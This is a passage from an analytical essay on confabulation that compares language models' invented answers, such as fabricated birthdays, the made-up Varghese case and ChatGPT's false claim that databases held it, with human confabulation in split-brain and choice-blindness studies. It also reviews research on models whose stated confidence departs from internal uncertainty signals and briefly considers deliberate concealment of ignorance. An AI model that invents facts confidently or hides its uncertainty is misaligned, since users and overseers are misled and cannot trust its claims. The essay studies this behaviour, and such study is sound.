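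An answer may also have more than one sufficient cause. If a document correctly gives Marie Curie's birthday as 7 November, the model's answer may rest on both the document and the training text. Changing the date in the document might then leave the answer unchanged. This would be reasonable, since a well-informed reader who sees a misprint does not change her mind. Kevin McCain's account of basing handles such cases by requiring that the reasons be enough to produce the belief when its other direct causes are absent. A researcher could approximate this condition by giving the model a similar document about an invented person who does not appear in the training text. The result would show how the model generally treats such documents, but not whether it relied on the one about Curie.

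*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a related view, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. Other philosophers look instead at how the person would defend the belief if asked. A model's answer to that question is a poor guide to the grounds for its claim. When Schwartz questioned the *Varghese* case, ChatGPT cited two legal databases that did not contain it.

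To have good grounds for a claim, a model must pass the counterfactual test and also draw on a kind of source that is usually right. A model that copies a date from any page it receives will pass the test even when the page is a forgery.

### Access to reasons, or a reliable process?

Epistemologists disagree about whether a believer has to know what her grounds are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* explains that internalists require a person to be aware, or able to become aware, of the basis for a justified belief. Externalists deny this. According to the leading externalist theory, Goldman's 1979 reliabilism, a belief is justified if it was produced by a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as good eyesight but not guesswork. The required success rate is vague, but it is considerably more than half.

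Laurence BonJour's objection to reliabilism uses an imaginary clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's clairvoyance is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence that he has such a power or that anyone could. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thinks Norman's belief is unjustified because, from Norman's point of view, it might as well be a hunch.

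A model that gives Curie's birthday straight from its parameters is somewhat like Norman, the clairvoyant. A reliabilist will say the answer is well-grounded if such recall is usually right, while an internalist will ask what reason for it is accessible to the model. One reliabilist reply is that people judge a belief by comparing the process behind it with mental lists of processes they trust and distrust. Clairvoyance resembles processes most people distrust, so they reject Norman's belief even when told his clairvoyance is reliable. If this is correct, reluctance to call a chatbot's answer justified may show only that people have not yet decided whether to trust the process behind it.

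Internalism is also hard to satisfy for people who have forgotten where they learned about tigers. An internalist can say that such a person's present reason is that she feels sure and this feeling has usually been right. Whether a model could have a comparable reason depends on whether anything in it distinguishes facts it has learned from guesses. A document in the conversation comes closer to what internalists want, because the model can quote it and withdraw a claim that the document contradicts. But if access to a reason requires conscious awareness, quoting the document will not be enough.

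*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) concludes that models approximate reliabilist justification but lack internalist justification. On this view, models have something like what Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes, but not reflective knowledge, which also requires understanding why one's methods are good. They reliably transmit information that people have already justified.

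That description fits the answer about Curie's birthday well, but models cannot be reliable transmitters in everything they produce. When a model invents a birthday, it has nothing to transmit, because nobody had established that date. Hila also claims that models cannot evaluate evidence, which is hard to reconcile with Opus 4.5's diagnoses of the image-recognition network, since those usually matched the measurements.

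Hirstein's standard also requires that the person had no other reliable process available that would have stopped them from believing the claim, so the tools a model has matter. If an assistant has access to a complete database of court decisions and cites *Varghese* without checking it, its claim is ill-grounded even if its recall of cases is generally good. Without the database, the claim would still be ill-grounded unless the assistant's recall were reliable for cases of that kind.

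### Four birthdays

Four hypothetical outputs from one model make the definitions of confabulation easier to compare. In each case, the model states a birthday confidently and meets Hirstein's other conditions. It correctly gives Marie Curie's birthday, which appears in many documents. For a minor composer born on 5 May, it gives 3 May, because most reference works have copied an early mistake. For a dentist whom the training text never mentions, it invents 4 June, but the dentist was born in October. For another unmentioned dentist, it invents 12 February, which happens to be right.

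Bernecker's and Michaelian's definitions concern memories of a person's own past. To apply them to a language model, we have to treat its training text as past experience and producing a date as remembering.

| Output | Epistemic (Hirstein) | Causal (Bernecker) | Simulationist (Michaelian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie, true | Not confabulated: recall of well-attested dates is reliable | Not confabulated: the date depends on the records | Not confabulated: a reliable process gave a true result |
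| Composer, false | Not confabulated, unless an available check would have exposed the error | Not confabulated: the date depends on the records, which are wrong | Not confabulated: a reliable process gave a false result |
| First dentist, false | Confabulated: the date is a guess | Confabulated: the date depends on no record of her | Confabulated: the process is unreliable |
| Second dentist, true | Confabulated: the date is still a guess | Confabulated: it matches the truth by luck | Confabulated: an unreliable process gave a true result |

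The definitions mostly agree, though for different reasons. A definition based on falsehood would reverse the verdicts on the composer and the second dentist. The model would then be confabulating when it repeats an error from a reference book, but not when it makes up a date that happens to be correct.

The model's answer about the composer's birthday is not a success on any of these accounts. Bernecker denies that a faithful copy of a mistake is a memory, because he thinks memories must be true. Michaelian would class it as misremembering, which he defines as a false result from a reliable process. If the false date had come from a document in the conversation, it would be more like his example of someone who relearns an event from an inaccurate diary. The answer also depended on the model's sources rather than on the truth. The model would have given a different date if the reference works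 had printed one, but it gave 3 May even though the composer was born on another date.

The second dentist represents a small but predictable group. If a model guesses blindly at the birthdays of 1,000 people, ignoring leap years, it should get

1,000 × 1/365 ≈ 2.7

of them right. About three of the answers will be veridical confabulations, and there is a 94 per cent chance of at least one. Anyone who checks the dates against a register will mark those answers correct, and nothing in their wording will distinguish them from Curie's. Their grounds are no better than those of the other 997.

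Reliabilists have to decide which process the guesses belong to. Suppose a model is asked for 10,000 birthdays. It gets 98 per cent of the 9,000 well-attested ones right and guesses the other 1,000, which belong to people absent from its training. It will give about 8,823 correct answers, or 88 per cent. If the process is "answering questions about birthdays", it is fairly reliable, and the guesses seem to count as reliably produced. If the process is "answering questions about people absent from training", it is right less than 0.3 per cent of the time.

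Beebe proposes, roughly, that we divide a process until no further division would change its reliability. That separates the dentists from Curie. But if we may divide on any basis, we could also separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. The lucky ones would then form a perfectly reliable class, and veridical confabulation would disappear. Dutant and Olsson object more generally that the proposal threatens to make reliability the same as truth. The natural remedy is to divide only by differences in how the model produces its answers. We could then separate cases where training left a usable trace of a birthday from cases where the model guesses, but we could not divide the guesses by whether they turn out to be right.

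The causal and simulationist definitions give different results when a model can make a good inference. Suppose a user asks which country a particular Guðrún Jónsdóttir was born in, and no training text mentions her. Her name suggests that the answer is probably Iceland. Since such answers are usually right, the simulationist definition does not count this one as a confabulation. A strict extension of the causal definition does, because the answer depends on no record of her. That seems to be a fault in the extension, since Bernecker was explaining how remembering fails, and someone who infers a birthplace from a name need not be trying to remember anything. For models, then, the causal test should be whether the answer depends on something that supports it, which may be a general pattern instead of a record of the particular fact.

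### Are all of a model's claims groundless?

A more sweeping objection would put all four birthdays in the same class. It starts from what Stevan Harnad in 1990 called the symbol grounding problem. People connect the word "tea" with tea by seeing it, drinking it and occasionally spilling it, but the symbols in an ordinary computer program connect only with other symbols. Chacón Sartori says that language models inherit a version of this problem because regularities in text entirely shape their output. The objection then goes:

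1. A claim has grounds only if the claimant's words connect with the things they stand for.
2. The words of a system trained on text connect only with other words.
3. Therefore none of its claims has grounds, and it confabulates even when it gives Curie's birthday correctly.

Some writers accept something like the second premise but not the conclusion. In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) hold that models predict word patterns instead of reasoning in a grounded way. They advise people making important decisions to treat any response as a simulation of plausible belief until someone shows otherwise. But they reserve "hallucination" for fluent output that is untrue.

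The conclusion that all of a model's answers are confabulation erases the difference between a known fact and an invented one. The same model gets nearly all well-documented birthdays right and about three in 1,000 of the others. Its answers about Curie would have been different if the records had been different, but no record influenced its answers about the dentists. A lawyer deciding whether to cite a case needs to know which kind of answer she has. If we call both kinds confabulation, we will need another word for invented answers like those that got Schwartz into trouble.

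The first premise also conflates two meanings of "grounding": what gives words their meaning, and what makes a particular claim likely to be true. C had spent years around aircraft and knew what the word meant as well as anyone, yet he had no grounds for saying that he had worked on them the year before. Conversely, people know that Marie Curie was born in 1867 though nobody now alive saw it. They learned the date from records or other people, as we all learned our own birthdays. A chain of writing also connects her birth to the model's answer, and if she had been born a day later, the answer would very probably be different.

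Someone could reply that people at least understand the records, because they have experience of births and days, whereas a model trained only on text does not. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends a strong view of this kind. It argues that a model's "and" means nothing, even if the model follows the usual rules for the word, moving from two statements to their conjunction and back. Some philosophers think that following these rules gives "and" its meaning, but the paper holds that the model's outputs express no propositions, so its "and" has nothing to join.

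If that is right, the model's sentences about Curie and the dentist are neither true nor false. In that case the model has made no claim, so it cannot have made an ill-grounded one. It fails Hirstein's first condition, and the third does not apply. The strongest version of the objection therefore implies that language models never confabulate, which is the opposite of the conclusion it was meant to support.

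## Does the system register that it does not know?

Suppose a language model does make claims and some of them are ill-grounded. By Hirstein's definition, it confabulates only if it also does not know that the claim is ill-grounded, should know this, and is confident. Doctors judge a patient's confidence partly from his tone, but tone is a poor guide with a model. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Each answer implied that it had the information, but together they suggest that it had no settled answer.

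### Disagreement between answers

Semantic entropy turns this kind of disagreement into a number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put each question to a model ten times and sorted the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Another language model judges whether they do. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

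H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

(The full version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but the simple version works about as well and needs only the text of the answers.)

Suppose a model gives someone's birthday as 3 May in nine answers out of ten and as 9 August in the other. The entropy, in units called nats, is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

If the ten answers split 4/3/2/1 over four dates, it is

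−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

Ten different dates would give the maximum, about 2.30, and ten identical ones would give zero.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts mistakes, using six models on trivia, science, general knowledge and simple mathematics. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer is rated more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, where guessing would score 0.5. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.69, because it also rises when a model phrases the same answer in different ways. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70. In one example, the sorting step wrongly separated answers that gave only a year from answers that gave the full date, so semantic entropy indicated doubt where there was none.

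A model can evidently be worse at judging its own answer than an outsider who compares several of its answers. Farquhar and colleagues remark that models "just don't know they know what they don't know". This is possible because the uncertainty is in the probabilities from which the program picks, for example, a date, while the resulting text contains only the date it picked.

Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computation the method needs or to make its measurements finer-grained. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) lists probes that estimate semantic entropy from the network's internal state in a single run, without generating five or ten answers, and variants that use degrees of similarity instead of separate groups. The method works less well on long tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that for agents, which are models that carry out many steps by themselves,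 measures of uncertainty predicted failure poorly until the task was nearly over.

### Errors that never vary

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct form of a protein and sometimes a related but incorrect one. The definition excludes consistent mistakes learned from bad sources, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, which the researchers think have different causes.

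Their usage is narrower than any of the philosophers' definitions. It rightly excludes the minor composer's birthday that a model copies from faulty reference books. But it also excludes lucky guesses and groundless answers that happen to be stable, so a patient who told the same invented story every morning would not be confabulating.

Stable errors are common enough to matter. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but its AUROC for the repeated errors was between 0.36 and 0.54, roughly chance or worse. This is because some correct answers vary a little and so look less certain than an error that never does. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

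Some repeated errors presumably come from falsehoods in the training text. If most did, different models should share them, but a large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which one Qwen model repeated an error. So some may be inventions that a particular model always produces. The number of errors that count as repeated also depends on the temperature, which Tan and colleagues set at half the level Farquhar's team used. At the higher setting, some of these errors might have varied.

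A model can also be certain and wrong when it has the right answer available. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, chose questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then put them in a slightly different setting, such as a request from a child with a school project. The model then got some of them wrong. In between 10 and 40 per cent of these wrong answers, depending on the model and the measure, its certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In those cases, neither its probabilities nor its repeated answers indicated the error.

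### Asking the model how sure it is

Hirstein's sixth condition is that the confabulator is confident, and the obvious test is to ask. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested four open models with between four and eight billion parameters. Half of the 200 questions had known answers, and the other half invited invention, for instance by asking about fictional diseases or people who never existed. The models stated the highest confidence when they were inventing. An invented answer received higher stated confidence than a correct one about two times in three (AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36).

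That would be a striking match for the calm certainty of some patients, but the evidence is thin. Mason and Anand give little detail about how they collected the ratings and no separate results for each model. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether inventions come with higher or lower entropy per token, the measure they recommend in place of stated confidence. By contrast, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of about this size give near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A model that always gave 95 per cent confidence would score 0.5, not 0.3.

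Larger models do better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 four-option questions and asked for a probability with every answer. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better: an answer given with 80 per cent confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing.

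Some of these questions had answers that no model could be expected to have, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models gave about 25 per cent, which was actually too low, because they guessed right more often than that. So these models can report ignorance when it is obvious. (The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a good score does not come from self-assessment alone.)

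*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found moderate overconfidence in 11 somewhat older models. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their stated chance of success was 34.2 per cent, while the true chance was 9.6 per cent.

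A much stronger model showed the most extreme overconfidence, on a much harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It settled nine of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open.

| Study | Models | Task | Result |
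|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and Anand | 4 small open models | Half the questions invite invention | Confidence highest on inventions |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | 15 commercial models | Four-option questions | Best models match one person; five do worse than a random guesser |
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models | School-style tests, trivia, lifespans | 88% confident, 79% correct |
| Khaitan and colleagues | 1 frontier model | Open conjectures | 62% confident, 10% solved |

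These results conflict less than they seem to. Khaitan and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology between metacognitive bias (being too confident or not confident enough overall) and metacognitive sensitivity (being more confident when right than when wrong). The model they tested was badly biased towards overconfidence but fairly sensitive, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved three of the eight problems on which its stated confidence was 80 to 89 per cent, and two of the 42 on which it was 50 to 59 per cent. The bias is partly an effect of the design, because a list of problems that a model rates itself likely to solve will include a disproportionate number on which it is overconfident. The model also solved only nine problems, which is too few to measure its sensitivity precisely.

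How well a model registers that it does not know also depends on the task and on the model's size. A multiple-choice question with four options suggests 25 per cent as the figure for a pure guess, while a question about an invented disease is worded as if the disease exists. Within each model family in *ConfidenceBench*, the larger model of a generation scored better. Similarly, in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the stated probabilities of the strongest models fitted their decisions best. There is therefore no single answer to whether language models meet Hirstein's sixth condition. A small model that reports 95 per cent for everything meets it trivially, and a large one meets it for some inventions but not others.

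### A signal that does not reach the answer

A network's internal state may reflect uncertainty that its answer doesn't show. For example, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small model that repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a mathematical question, although its internal state lay close to the direction associated with uncertainty.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied such warnings in three model families with seven or eight billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right, then trained a probe to predict this from the model's internal state. In one model, the probe accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in accuracy on new questions. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes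 relied on nearly perpendicular directions (a cosine below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction), so the internal signal that tracked the model's chance of being right had little to do with the confidence it stated. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the two directions pointed against each other. *ConfidenceBench* also required an answer and a rating together, and its best models did well, so this last effect may be limited to small models.

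Miao and Ungar conclude that models have an internal signal of confidence but fail to read it out accurately. When they read the internal estimate themselves and pushed the stated confidence towards it, calibration improved four- to sevenfold. However, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) presents evidence that a model evaluates its answer while producing it, before any request for a rating, and later retrieves this evaluation when stating its confidence. Both findings could be right if the stored evaluation is genuine but poor.

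The fullest evidence of a gap between signal and answer concerns models that take in video as well as text. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, used a physics simulator to make 1,404 matched pairs of items. One member of a pair shows, for instance, where a ball ends up. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question itself has no answer. A good model should answer the first and decline the second. Its score is

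accuracy × max(0, correct abstentions − false abstentions)

with all three as proportions. A model that answers 70 per cent of the answerable items correctly, declines 40 per cent of the unanswerable ones and wrongly declines 2 per cent of the answerable ones gets 0.7 × 0.38, or about 0.27. A model that always answers gets zero, and so does one that always declines.

The best of 16 models scored 0.292. In samples from six models, between 87 and 99 per cent of the unsupported answers described things that the video did not show. The prompt asked for an answer and did not mention declining, which might justify an honest guess, but most of the replies were not honest guesses.

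The models did much better when told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. GPT-5 on its high setting increased the share of unanswerable items it declined from 10 to 57 per cent, while its false abstentions rose only from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. Without usable information about which items were unanswerable, it should have started declining the answerable ones nearly as often.

Pramono and colleagues could examine the internal states of only three small open models. Probes trained on one kind of unanswerable item often detected another, with an AUROC of up to 0.91 in the main model, though some transfers were close to chance. The probes worked about as well on items for which the model had confidently invented an answer. Adding the "unanswerable" direction to the main model's internal state raised the share of answerable items it declined from 11 to 54 per cent when the prompt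 included the option to decline, but only from 0 to 1 per cent under the ordinary prompt. The ordinary prompt blocked the effect less in the second model and not at all in the third, so this blocking is not a general feature of such networks.

### Unawareness, indifference or concealment?

Researchers can read a signal in a network without the system knowing what it indicates, just as a blood test can show that a man is short of iron before he knows it. Hirstein's fourth condition depends on whether the rest of the system can use the signal, for example to decline to answer, to search or to lower its stated confidence.

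A system that can't register that it does not know is unaware in much the sense that the definition requires. The small models that Miao and Ungar studied come close to this when they rate themselves. Models also come close when they repeat the same error, since even probes of the internal state detected repeated errors less well than errors that varied.

GPT-5's response to a single added sentence looks more like indifference, because the information was available but did not affect its answers until the prompt made it relevant. This resembles bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, though it may only be obedience, like that of a student who guesses in an exam because she was told to attempt every question. The fourth condition may still hold here, since a person who would realise she was guessing if asked, but has not considered it, arguably does not yet know it.

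To conceal its ignorance, the system would have to use the signal to mislead, perhaps by sounding sure where the reader cannot check and hedging where she can. A gap between signal and answer is not enough to show this, and none of these experiments tested for it. The reversed confidence in Mason and Anand's results could reflect concealment, but it could also occur because inventing a plausible syndrome may produce less hesitation than recalling an obscure fact.

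The written reasoning of some models comes closer to showing that they register not knowing. In between 17 and 24 per cent of the sampled cases, models with a reasoning stage expressed a doubt that they then left out of their answer. A Qwen model expressed doubt most often, but on some items it declined to answer less often than its counterpart without reasoning. If its written reasoning is accurate, it registered its ignorance when it expressed doubt, and so was not confabulating by Hirstein's definition. But it may instead have resolved the doubt badly and answered in good faith, as people also do.

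Most theories of human confabulation describe a different failure from the models'. On Schnider's account the warning signal never occurs, and on Moscovitch's the false memory feels right. The patients in Granada are a closer match, because they apparently could check their memories but didn't. Their therapist advised them not to guess, which is nearly the same instruction as the sentence added to the models' prompts. But the patients then gave more correct answers, whereas most models declined more often and their accuracy hardly changed. The patients' improvement also carried over to new material without a reminder, while the models improved only when the instruction was in the prompt.

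### Should a machine know?

Hirstein's "should" implies no blame. We use the word in the same way when we say what a car should do if it is working properly. It could therefore apply to a machine, but only if there is a standard for working properly. For a base model the standard is predicting text, and a network that gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 fully meets it. The standard is different for an assistant that people use to get information. A heater built with its thermostat wired backwards works as it was built to, but not as it should. Similarly, an assistant that training has pushed towards guessing could work as it was trained to, but not as it should.

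The standard must also be one that a well-made system could meet. Otherwise, every model would fail it for missing things that none could detect. GPT-5 could evidently have declined many more of the unanswerable items than it did. Repeated errors are harder to detect, because a network may contain little that distinguishes them from its correct answers. Tan and colleagues detected more of them by having a second model read the first one's answers, which raised the AUROC in one test from 0.73 to 0.83. So whether the system should have known depends on whether "the system" includes a second model or a search engine that its makers could have added.

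If "should" expresses a duty, it is hard to see how a current model could have one, and the people around it are the natural candidates. Mason and Anand argue that only the system's owner is responsible, partly on the basis of a small theorem. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest system should give the conclusion with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the study exists, and abstain with a probability of at least 1 − ε if it doesn't. A system whose reply depends only on the question would have to meet both requirements at once. This is impossible when ε is below one half, because the two probabilities would add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1.

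The proof is valid, but a trained model's reply also depends on its training text, and if the study existed, other papers might well have cited it. The theorem therefore covers only cases in which the study's existence would have left no trace in that text. Mason and Anand add that users who see only the model's output cannot tell a grounded answer from a plausible invention, while the owner can inspect the network. Owners therefore have the best means of checking, and plausibly the greatest duty to check, but not the only means or duty. Anyone can ask a question ten times and compare the answers, and Schwartz could have looked up *Varghese* before he cited it.

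A duty of this kind would not satisfy the fifth condition anyway, because that condition concerns what the confabulator itself should know. A pharmacist who leaves an out-of-date label on a bottle should know better, but that does not make the label a confabulator. A model can meet the condition only in the sense of "should" that applies to cars, and only for inventions that a well-made assistant would have caught.

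## When people and models explain their own choices, do they report or invent?

A court clerk could check records to establish that *Varghese* did not exist, but there are no such records of why people make their choices. Psychologists therefore test people's explanations with experiments in which the experimenter knows something about the cause of a choice that the person does not. Researchers can do the same with language models, and they can also observe and change what happens inside them.

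### A shovel for the chicken shed

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, a picture flashed on the patient's left reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but usually cannot speak. Michael Gazzaniga describes the best-known result in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a snowstorm to a patient's right hemisphere and a bird's foot to the left hemisphere, and asked the patient to pick a related picture with each hand. The left hand picked a shovel and the right hand a chicken. They asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. The patient answered from the left hemisphere, which had not seen the snow, and said the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

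*A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes another test with a patient, P.S., who could read with both hemispheres. When the researchers flashed the command "stand up" to his right hemisphere, he stood, and when they asked why, he said he needed to stretch. Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that constantly looks for explanations. LeDoux and his colleagues connected them with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when events do not match their expectations. P.S. found his body doing something he had not decided to do, and giving a reason removed the mismatch.

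People who don't know why they did something are confabulating only if they also give a reason. *Split-Brain*, a review of this research, mentions a patient called Joe whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after his right hemisphere had seen the word "Texas". His remarks showed no insight into why he had drawn it. The patient with the shovel did give a reason, and it was a sensible guess for someone who could see only a chicken and a shovel, but surgery had cut the speaking hemisphere off from the real cause. Most people's brains are not divided like this, so their reasons need separate tests.

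### Four identical pairs of stockings

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published experiments on people with no brain injury. In one, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for reasons, they mentioned qualities such as the knit or the sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

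In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did a word-association task. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide" for a detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known detergent or their mothers using it.

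Results like this show that something influenced a group's answers, but not whose answers it changed. If the share of "Tide" answers rises from 10 to 20 per cent, about half the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway, and a student who says he thought of Tide because his mother uses it may be right. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their hidden causes may often have been necessary but not sufficient, so that the reasons people gave could have mattered too.

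The stockings seem to avoid this problem, because no pair was better than the others. But Bortolotti shows in *Stranger than Fiction* that people in different situations could give the same answer. Three shoppers might each say they chose the rightmost pair because it was the brightest. Sylvia chose it because she thought it looked brighter, so she is wrong about the stockings but right about her reason. Roberto chose it because of its position and is confabulating. Swati also chose it because of its position, but she takes the question as a request to justify her choice and isn't trying to describe its cause. Bortolotti thinks most of the shoppers in the actual study were like Roberto, which is plausible but hard to show from their answers alone.

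The position effect is less general than the experiment suggests. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several later studies in which people choosing among pens, chairs or pictures favoured the middle. Ben Newell and David Shanks have argued that position did not determine the shoppers' choices. Bortolotti replies that, whatever the true cause was, the shoppers could still have been confabulating. The stockings were identical, so a difference in sheerness cannot explain the choices, though a mistaken belief that one pair was sheerer could.

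An invented reason may also mention a real feature. Bortolotti imagines Freya, who chooses a nightgown because it is on the right but says she chose it because it is softer than the others. The nightgown is softer, but that is not why she chose it, so checking the nightgown would make her explanation look better than it is.

### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect when an individual gives reasons for a choice they did not make. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a magician's trick with hidden cards to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

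Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some five, and some as long as they liked. Even with unlimited time and faces that looked little alike, they noticed at most 27 per cent of the swaps at the time. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

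Some reasons were clearly invented. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair, which only the other woman had. A few reasons fitted the original choice instead, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen the woman for her smile. Many others would have suited either face. Independent raters who did not know which trials had been swapped found no difference in detail, emotion or certainty between the explanations from swapped and ordinary trials.

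The similarity between reports in ordinary and swapped trials doesn't establish that people ordinarily confabulate their reasons. Johansson and colleagues mention this radical reading, which would make truthful reporting the claim that needs proof. A forged banknote may look exactly like a real one, but that is no evidence that all banknotes are forged. In an ordinary trial, a participant who says she liked the woman's smile may be remembering what attracted her. In a swapped trial, she may construct a reason from the picture in her hand because she has no cause to suspect it is the wrong one.

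The effect extends beyond quick judgements about strangers. In a later experiment, the same group secretly exchanged samples that people had tasted or smelled, and participants detected no more than a third of the exchanges. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (Keeling, 2018) discusses a third experiment, on moral opinions. Participants rated their agreement with ethical statements from 1 to 9, and the experimenters then reversed some of the statements. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one of two altered positions as their own. Two people had agreed that an action which might harm the innocent can be permissible. When the experimenters presented them with the opposite view, both defended it, one by saying that innocents should never be hurt.

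### Do people learn their own reasons as an observer would?

Nisbett and Wilson argued that when someone asks us why we did something, we judge what would plausibly cause a person to act that way, as we would if we were explaining a stranger's behaviour, rather than looking back at the process that led to it. This would explain why people cite softness rather than position on a table as their reason for preferring a pair of stockings, since only softness seems a plausible reason.

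Nisbett and a colleague tested this by asking women to read an application for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts in it, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how much each fact had influenced each judgement. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed what influence such facts would have. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

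| Judgement | Readers' reports and the true influences | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their judgements of intelligence and almost entirely wrong about what had influenced their other judgements. In each case, their reports closely resembled the guesses of observers with no access to their minds. For intelligence, the observers' guesses correlated with the true influences at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description.

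A report of a reason, unlike a good guess, is linked internally to the state that produced the choice, so if that state had been different, the words would have been different too. A man who infers from his own outburst that he must be angry isn't reporting in this sense, because his words depend on his anger only through behaviour that his neighbour could also see. If people or models explain their choices better than an observer can, that is good evidence of an internal link. Failing to do better is weaker evidence that there isn't one, because an honest report and a good guess will agree when the real reason is obvious.

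Keeling thinks the observer theory doesn't explain why people invent the kinds of reason they do. The shoppers said what was good about the stockings, not what might have caused their choice, such as a habit of choosing things on the right. In experiments by Wilson and others, participants made up such reasons in writing even though the experimenters had told them nobody would read them. That counts against the common suggestion that people confabulate to avoid embarrassment.

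Keeling also argues that we are more prone to wrongly credit ourselves with good reasons than to wrongly credit others. In one study, people who had done well on a test tended to think it was a good test. When they learned about this bias, they recognised it more easily in another participant's judgement than in their own. If we used the same method to understand ourselves and others, as the observer theory holds, our mistakes should be similar. A defender of the theory could attribute the difference to misleading evidence from our own thoughts and feelings, but people's opinions of the other participant's judgement hardly changed when experimenters gave them an account of what that participant had been thinking. Keeling adds that the shoppers' extra evidence counted against their explanation, since the stockings looked alike and they presumably had no memory of comparing their sheerness.

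Her own explanation is that people feel they ought to know the reasons for their attitudes, and want to have met this obligation. If someone says they prefer an expensive yogurt because the advertising made it look sophisticated, we tend to think something is wrong with the preference, even if they are right about the cause. Because people want to have had a proper reason, they deceive themselves without intending to, giving too much weight to evidence that they had one and overlooking signs that they did not.

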